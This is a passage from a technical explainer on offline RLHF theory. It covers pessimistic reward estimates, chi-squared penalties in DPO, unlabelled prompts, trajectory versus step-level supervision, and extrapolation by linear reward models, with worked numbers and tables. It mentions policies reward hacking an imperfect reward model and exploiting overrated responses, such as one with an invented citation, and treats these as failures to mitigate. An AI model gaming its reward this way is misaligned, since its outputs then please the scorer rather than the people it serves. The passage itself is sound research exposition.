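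Without any new data, the pessimistic choice is to stop at the mouth. But this works only if the correct reward is among the candidates.

Zhan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method does at least as well as the baseline and performs nearly as well as any policy the data covers. But searching over all plausible reward models is computationally hard, and Song and colleagues consider the method impractical for language models. They also conjecture that an ordinary KL penalty cannot replace it. If they are right, reinforcement learning without explicit pessimism would need more than coverage of the best policy.

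Practical versions lower the score of a response when the reward model is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes that the reward model should output a distribution of possible scores, from which a formula computes one effective score for training. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, one standard rule of this kind gives an effective score of

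$$m - \frac{s^2}{2\tau},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means more caution. With $\tau = 1$, an ordinary response with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 keeps a score of 0.98. A response with an invented citation, with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, drops to about 0.48. Pessimism also works without a separate reward model. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) builds it into a version of DPO, along with a correction for corrupted labels and a penalty for length.

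Two recent results limit the case for caution. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a situation in which pessimism fails completely. Suppose the learner knows that one of two responses is good but not which. Each response scores 0 under one of the remaining reward models. A pessimistic method uses the minimum score across those models, so it gives both responses 0, the same as a response known to be bad, and has no reason to pick either over the bad one.

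*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies policies that train first on fixed comparisons and later against a reward model. In its experiments with reasoning models, a stronger penalty in the first stage led to more damage from reward hacking in the second, although the penalty might be expected to make the second stage safer by keeping the policy closer to familiar responses. Policies trained with the stronger penalty wrote less varied responses than those the reward model had learned from. Their responses fell in regions where the reward model had few training examples and an ensemble of reward models disagreed. Developers who plan a second stage should therefore check how varied the policy's responses are after the first, and not simply choose the largest $\beta$.

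### Penalties stronger than KL

The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it punishes large ratios lightly. A policy can give some response 10% of the time, when the reference policy gives it about once in 570,000, at a KL divergence of just 1. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this makes the KL penalty too weak to prevent overoptimisation. They use the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself:

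$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

For the policy just described, it is about 5,700. The new method changes one line of DPO's code, replacing $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ with $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Huang and colleagues prove that, with this change, coverage of a single good policy is enough. Earlier pessimistic methods needed much more computation to achieve this.

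The stronger penalty also limits real improvements. In the first example of three responses, training with the KL penalty raises the best one's share from 1% to 80%. With the combined penalty and the same $\beta$, its share rises only to about 5%. Lowering $\beta$ would allow a larger change but weaken the protection against overrated responses. The method cannot distinguish a rare, excellent response from one that the reward model overrates. If good responses are rare under the reference policy, the developer gains more by sampling and labelling them than by adjusting the penalty.

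### More prompts without more labels

Reinforcement learning can also use prompts for which no comparisons exist, as the last stage of InstructGPT's training did. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, call this out-of-preference data and distinguish three sources of error. The reward model may be wrong, the responses used for training may not represent what the policy writes, and the prompts may not represent what users ask. DPO on a fixed dataset is subject to all three. Sampling the policy's own responses reduces the second error, and adding prompts reduces the third.

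The researchers tested this on artificial problems with known rewards. The table shows how far each policy's average reward fell short of the best possible. The last column gives the results with ten unlabelled prompts for every comparison.

| Problem | Comparisons | DPO | Reward model, same prompts | Reward model, extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, matching features | 20 | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
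| Linear, different features | 20 | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural network | 50 | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

In the linear problems, most of the gain came from using the policy's own responses. In the neural network problem, extra prompts added a further gain of about the same size, and just two extra prompts per comparison reduced the shortfall to 0.197. The first two rows differ in whether the policy and the reward model use the same features. When the features differ, a policy that fits the comparisons well can behave quite differently on other prompts, and training on those prompts corrects this.

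Unlabelled prompts are easy to obtain, and one public collection contains a million from real users. But they add no information about what people want, so they don't correct the reward model's errors. If all the comparisons are in English, adding German prompts trains the policy to maximise scores that nobody has checked in German. It makes sense to add prompts freely in areas where the reward model agrees with people on a fresh sample, and to collect comparisons in other areas before adding prompts there.

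### Judging whole trajectories or single steps

For an agent, one can measure coverage over whole trajectories or at each step. Zhan and colleagues prove that a dataset can have a ratio of $C$ at every step but $C^H$ over a trajectory of $H$ steps. They also prove that good coverage at each step is not always enough when people compare whole trajectories.

A two-step task shows why. At each step the agent chooses A or B, and the first choice doesn't affect the state at the second. The dataset contains only the trajectories AA and BB, in equal numbers, so each action appears half the time at each step. A policy that plays AB therefore has a step ratio of 2. Suppose people find AA and BB equally good. Then A might be better at the first step and worse by the same amount at the second, which would make AB the best trajectory, or the reverse might be true, which would make AB the worst. More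 comparisons of AA with BB wouldn't show which is true, but one reliable judgement of a single step would.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, obtain a better result by assuming that a single policy produced all the data and chose each action from the current state alone. Such a policy would also have played AB and BA. If the aim is to maximise the sum of the rewards over all steps, the number of trajectories needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows as

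$$\frac{H^4\,C}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is the step ratio of the best policy. With a reward recorded at every step, the best known lower limit grows as $H^3$. For a 50-step task, judging only whole trajectories could therefore require about 50 times as many of them, ignoring constants. Each trajectory needs one label instead of 50, however, so the total number of labels grows at the same rate. Comparisons between trajectories give the same dependence on $H$ and $C$, apart from constants that depend on how people's choices relate to the rewards. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) had already shown that labels on outcomes are no harder to learn from than labels on steps, up to factors that grow as a power of $H$.

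These results are less useful for language models than they seem. A language model's state includes all the text so far, so once two responses differ, they never reach the same state again. At the last token, the step ratio equals the ratio for the whole response, which can grow exponentially with the response's length. The distinction between the two ratios matters most for robots and game players, which can reach the same state in many ways.

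The favourable result also depends on adding up rewards. Suppose a task has 20 stages with two options each, and an attempt succeeds only if every choice is right. If the data consists of random attempts, about one in a million succeeds. The step ratio is only 2, but Ren and Xie prove that for tasks of this kind with $H$ stages, a learner given only success or failure can need more than $2^{H-2}$ attempts to get within 0.125 of the best success rate, or about 262,000 for 20 stages. If someone marked each choice as right or wrong, a single attempt would reveal the correct option at every stage. A person comparing two failed attempts could also provide information by preferring the one with more correct choices, but not if told to judge only the outcome.

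*The Critical Horizon* (2026) considers intermediate schemes, in which someone labels every $k$-th step. Without such labels, the only evidence about a step is its effect on the final outcome. If a faulty step lowers the success rate from 60% to 55%, reliably detecting the difference takes about 1,500 attempts with the fault and 1,500 without it. Step labels are therefore most useful when single mistakes have small or delayed effects.

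People can also compare two actions in the same state. Zhan and colleagues show that the dataset then has to cover the states the best policy visits and the actions available there, but not whole trajectories. But their analysis assumes that people judge each action by what would follow if the agent behaved optimally afterwards. As the experiments on beliefs showed, people may expect the agent to behave differently.

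### Carrying knowledge to unseen responses

Coverage is often better than the probability ratio suggests, because the ratio treats every response as unrelated to every other. If a reward model has learned from comparisons about cooking and history that people dislike rambling, it can apply this to questions about gardening. In a small example from Song and colleagues, each of three responses has two features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them.

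| Response | Features | True reward | Reference policy | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | 33% | 11% |
| Second | (0.5, 0.5) | 5.5 | 33% | 26% |
| Third | (0, 1) | 10 | 33% | 64% |

The weights here are 1 and 10. The paper prints them in the opposite order, which would make the first response the best, and the example would not work. The dataset contains only comparisons between the first two responses, which show that the second is better by 4.5. The features change by the same amount from the second response to the third, so a linear model predicts that the third is better by another 4.5. With $\beta = 5$, training then gives the probabilities in the last column.

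The third response has an infinite coverage ratio relative to the dataset, yet the policy learns to prefer it. An error of 0.1 in the measured gap leads to an error of only 0.2 in the predicted gap between the first and third responses. Agarwal and colleagues therefore define coverage by how much larger the reward errors can be on the best policy's responses than on the data. When rewards depend on a few shared features, this condition can be much weaker than a limit on probability ratios.

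The example also explains why DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its training data. The second response wins most of its comparisons, but its probability still falls from 33% to 26% because the policy has moved towards a better response. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and comparisons among only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while the preferred responses became less likely on average.

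But falling probabilities don't by themselves show that training succeeded. The leaking policy in the counterexample also makes both of its covered responses less likely. In the simulation with 500 unrelated responses, probability moved to unseen responses regardless of their quality. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that DPO has no mechanism for promoting a good response that the comparisons don't cover. This result holds where responses share nothing that the policy can learn from.

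Extrapolation succeeds when each feature that matters varies in the data and the relationship continues beyond the data, and fails otherwise. If the second feature were length, and people liked longer answers only up to a point, the third response might be worth 0. The comparisons between the first two would stay the same, so the linear model would still predict 10. The feeding robot's reward model failed in this way when it extended a correct trend past the patient's mouth.

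Comparisons of covered responses don't show whether the reward model will rank other responses as people do. To test this, a developer can leave one kind of response, such as the longest tenth, out of the training comparisons and check whether the model still ranks that kind as people do. If it does, letting the policy move moderately beyond the data is a reasonable risk. Otherwise, the policy should stay close to the covered responses until people have judged some of the others.
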